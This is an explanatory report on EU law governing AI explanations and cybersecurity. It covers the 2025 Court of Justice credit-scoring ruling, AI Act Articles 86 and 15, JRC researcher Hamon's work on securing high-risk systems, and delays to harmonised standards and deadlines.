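The EU Court of Justice settled much of the legal dispute in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula is not enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result.

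That fits the bank in Hamon's article well, because a simple scoring model can supply a counterfactual. The ruling is less favourable to his third way. The Court made no exception for models that nobody can explain, so a published DPIA could supplement the individual explanation but not replace it. Under the ruling, a customer who gets a simple explanation without the technical details also has little means of checking that it is accurate. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and decide what to disclose. Researchers at the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE warn that credit scoring may come to rely on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables, which would make even an honest explanation hard to give.

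Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this also covers decisions in which a human has the final say. The systems covered include those used for credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, but Hamon's X-ray system would probably be covered as a triage tool.

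These rights don't guarantee a good explanation. In research published in 2025, legal experts answered a questionnaire and gave interviews about explanations of an automated credit decision. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, even though credit was supposed to be the easier of Hamon's two cases.

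## What do he and his colleagues say it takes to secure an AI system under the AI Act?

Hamon and his JRC colleagues argued in 2023 that the AI Act requires companies to secure the whole product they sell, and that good protection around an AI model can sometimes make up for the model's weaknesses. They also warned that some high-risk systems might not be able to meet this requirement. The Act has since become law, but the duties they analysed will not apply before December 2027, largely because the technical standards are late.

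### What Article 15 requires

The final wording, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than Hamon does. It treats errors, faults and inconsistencies as a matter of robustness (paragraph 4) and attacks on the system as a matter of cybersecurity (paragraph 5). Machine learning researchers tend to call both robustness, so engineers and lawyers can easily misunderstand each other. Nolte and colleagues wrote their legal analysis partly to match the legal terms to the technical ones.

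Parliament and the member states changed the cybersecurity wording after the Commission proposed it in 2021:

| | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers may try to alter | Use or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| Measures against AI-specific attacks | Prevent and control | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control |
| Threats named | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |
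| Resilience to errors and faults | "Resilient" | "As resilient as possible" |
| Benchmarks | Not mentioned | The Commission must encourage their development |

Hamon and his colleagues had already described both added threats in 2020: tampering with ready-made components (model poisoning) and extracting private data from a model (confidentiality attacks). The longer list of measures matters more in practice, because the final text also requires a company to plan how to detect and recover from attacks that get through.

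Article 15 does not specify how secure a system must be. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but "resilient" to attacks, which sounds stricter, although nobody can guarantee it. The next sentence softens the duty by requiring solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues list uncertainty about the required level of cybersecurity as one of the provision's legal problems.

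### Securing the system around the model

The Joint Research Centre published its guiding principles for meeting this requirement on 11 September 2023. A hospital's chest X-ray classifier, like the one in Hamon's work on explanations, can illustrate what they involve.

The duty in Article 15 applies to the AI system as a whole, so compliance can't be judged from the model alone. The model is one component, a large file of numbers used to turn an image into a probability of disease. The system a hospital buys also includes the link to the scanner, the image archive, the software that resizes each picture, the screen the doctor reads and the accounts of everyone who can log in.

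The company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, must then do a security risk assessment based on the system's design. For the classifier, this means asking who could alter an image between the scanner and the model, where the training images came from, and what would happen to a patient if the answer were wrong. It also means distinguishing attacks that need access to the hospital's internal network from those that anybody can try from home.

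Junklewitz, Hamon and their co-authors wanted providers to use the assessment to choose a combination of proven cybersecurity practices and controls specific to AI, and to maintain these protections for as long as the system is in use. For the hospital, ordinary practices include access controls, software updates and logs. AI-specific controls might include checking the training images for tampering and testing the model with adversarial examples. The hospital needs both because a fully patched server will still pass a subtly altered X-ray to the model, and a model trained to resist such images can't stop an intruder from editing the diagnosis afterwards.

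The authors also accepted that nobody knows how to secure AI models fully, and this is where their focus on the system becomes useful to providers. Suppose altered images fool the classifier nine times in ten. The scanner signs every image, and a signature check stops 95% of the altered ones. A radiologist then catches half of the wrong results that remain:

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225

About 2% of attacks succeed, although the model is as easy to fool as before. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the protections fail independently. An intruder who steals the signing key gets every altered image past the check, which raises the success rate to 45%. A radiologist who has come to trust the software may catch fewer than half.

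### Systems that may be unable to comply

The authors did not think this would always work. For some systems using emerging AI technologies, they warned, compliance "may not be feasible".

Suppose, for example, that a health insurer sets premiums with an app that examines photographs customers take of their own skin. Customers have a motive to fool the model and take the pictures themselves, so a signature would not show that a photograph is unaltered. No doctor looks at the result, so if altered photographs fool the model nine times in ten, nine attacks in ten succeed. The insurer could have a nurse take the photographs, but then it would have little reason to use an app.

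The warning is serious because a provider is not allowed to put a high-risk system on the EU market unless it meets the requirements. But the wording, "may not be feasible", is cautious. It doesn't specify a technology or include a test for distinguishing a system that cannot meet the requirements from one that needs more work.

Even with the focus on systems, a provider would find it difficult to argue that a good firewall excuses it from doing anything about the model. Under Article 15, the solutions must include measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate", so a provider who relies entirely on outside protection would have to explain why measures at the model were not appropriate. That argument might succeed for some attacks in the hospital's case, but it could not in the insurer's.

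Nolte and colleagues also examine the gap between systems and models, which creates a practical problem for the JRC's approach. Hamon and his colleagues were right that the law's security requirement applies to the whole system, but machine learning researchers mostly test models. They can report how often an attack fools a particular classifier, but much less often how it fares against a classifier, a signature check and a radiologist together. A provider therefore has to show that its system meets the requirement using evidence that is mostly about models.

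### Three obstacles to proving compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The provider of a medical classifier usually needs an outside certifier, but providers of most other high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and insurance pricing, assess their own systems. In their 2024 *IEEE Access* article, Hamon and colleagues looked for gaps in how such assessments deal with security and identified three challenges.

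One difficulty is the diversity and complexity of AI technologies. The term "AI system" covers both a small decision tree that sorts medical records and a neural network that reads scans. An attack on one may make no sense for the other, so an assessor can't run the same tests on every system. Even two neural networks for medical images may need different tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing two published studies. In one, researchers attacked a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial example, each at three strengths. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones, with no attacker involved.

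The next challenge is assessing AI-specific risks. With ordinary software, security teams can look up a known flaw in a public catalogue, check its severity and install a patch. They can't do this for a classifier's weakness to altered images, because it isn't a single flaw in a line of code. An attack's chance of success also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model, so two competent assessors could make different assumptions and reach different verdicts on the same product.

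The word "risk" also causes some confusion. In the AI Act it combines the probability and severity of harm, above all to people's health, safety and rights, while in cybersecurity it usually means loss or disruption to an organisation. An attack that makes the X-ray classifier miss one case of tuberculosis causes no loss or disruption to the hospital's computer department. An attack that takes the classifier offline for a day is a serious incident for that department but perhaps a minor one for patients. A provider who borrows a standard security method without adjusting it could wrongly rank the second attack as the greater risk.

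The remaining challenge is to develop systems that are secure by design, with protection built in from the start. Developers of ordinary software can follow established rules for writing safe code, but a trained model gets its behaviour from data, so much of its security depends on choices made before and during training. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. A developer who discovers this after training can't patch it and may have to retrain the model. An assessor who sees only the finished product will probably miss the problem, so the assessment has to cover where the data came from and how the developers used it in training.

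Hamon and colleagues concluded that established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI did not yet exist, and that developing them would take more research and cooperation between sectors. This conclusion is fair, but it gave little help to providers who had to complete the required paperwork.

### Cars and early work on standards

Hamon also worked on automated vehicles, where these difficulties are especially visible. He edited a 2023 volume with Kriston and others, then joined David Fernández Llorca, Junklewitz and several outside specialists in writing a 2024 paper on testing such vehicles. They argued that the AI components in driver assistance and automated driving require new test methods, and they included cybersecurity audits and explainability alongside road safety tests. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them mainly to vehicle safety law. Anyone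 writing new rules under that law must take the Act's requirements into account.

His part in the JRC's work on standards is smaller. In 2023, Josep Soler Garrido led reviews of existing and planned AI standards, with Hamon and Junklewitz among the co-authors. Tamponi and colleagues credit Soler Garrido's team with pointing out that providers need guidance on setting acceptable robustness thresholds, depending on how a system is used and what could go wrong. Soler Garrido and Ignacio Sanchez co-wrote a 2024 JRC report on harmonised standards, but Hamon was not an author.

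### Are the standards too vague?

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The Act's drafters left the detail of Article 15 to such standards, so the standards are supposed to set the missing threshold for compliance.

The 2024 JRC report called for a small number of standards that apply across sectors and are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They argue that robustness has no meaning until somebody specifies what must remain stable and against which disturbances. A filter for children's videos should avoid letting harmful clips through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. In a shop's theft detector, false alarms may be acceptable if it catches most thieves. "Robust" therefore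 refers to different kinds of performance in the two products.

Their medical comparison is slightly weaker than it looks, because the two studies differ partly in which Article 15 requirement they cover. Under the Act, the attacks on the kidney cancer classifier are a matter of cybersecurity, and the change of country for the tuberculosis classifier is a matter of robustness. A high-risk product has to satisfy both requirements. But the criticism that the Act sets no threshold for either is hard to answer. If a classifier's performance falls by five points on American patients, the provider cannot tell from the Act whether that is acceptable.

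They propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a repository where providers can suggest tests and describe their experience. The repository would help engineers more than lawyers, because its contents would be informative only and following them would give a provider no presumption of compliance.

The draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is more specific than these critics might have feared. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write such standards at the Commission's request. For each of the five kinds of threat in Article 15, it gives measures for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It also sets requirements for adversarial testing, for stating what the attacker is assumed to know and for acceptance criteria. The chapter on measures has about a page on generative AI, including large language models,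 and more than ten on the five threats.

The draft's structure is close to the JRC's reasoning in 2023. A provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, assesses the risks and only then chooses measures. Conventional computer security still applies but is outside the draft's scope. Hamon's group and the drafters were working from much the same article of the AI Act, so the similarity doesn't prove that the group influenced the draft.

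The drafters are more lenient than the JRC was on one point. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in the technical documentation. The health insurer from the earlier example might therefore be able to comply, but it would judge its own justification, because providers of insurance pricing systems assess their own compliance. The JRC's warning that some systems may be unable to comply could lose much of its practical effect unless the authorities that supervise the market read the documentation closely.

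### Late standards and new deadlines

European standards bodies were originally due to deliver by 30 April 2025. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the expected date then moved to early 2026. Several of the main texts were still unfinished that summer:

| Standard | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft sent out for comment in May; publication planned for January 2027 |
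| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Formal vote closed in June; publication planned for August |

The dates for risk management come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the dates for quality management come from a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. The cybersecurity draft reached the comment stage more than eight months after its due date. Standards for robustness are even less settled. Europe has adopted an international overview of ways to test neural networks, but it is a general technical report. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, a companion text on mathematical proofs of robustness had not become a European standard, and a third part, on adversarial attacks and changes in data, was only planned.

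Legislators responded by postponing the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for abandoning the original date of 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An X-ray classifier that is only a medical device gets the later date, but one that also sorts emergency patients could face the earlier one.

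If the cybersecurity standard comes out in January 2027 as planned, providers with the earlier deadline will have about eleven months to use it. They also need the Commission to cite it in the Official Journal, which may take longer.

Many products will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. The Act is stricter about systems intended for public authorities. This exemption fits poorly with the JRC's advice that security must be continuous. Attackers improve every year, but a provider who redesigns an old classifier to resist them could become subject to all the requirements it would avoid by leaving the design alone.

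Outsiders have had trouble following this work. Standards are copyrighted, and the German standards body DIN (2026) charged at least €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft, on which it took public comments until 15 July. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

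The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Some high-risk AI products that meet that law's requirements will also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices, so the maker of the X-ray classifier can't use this route.

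### Hamon's work since 2024

Hamon has no known work on security, standards or generative AI first published in 2025 or 2026. The JRC published a *Generative AI Outlook Report* in 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether he was one of its many contributors. His published views on Article 15 therefore date from before the final Act was in force, and he has not said in print whether the draft standard solves the problems he described.
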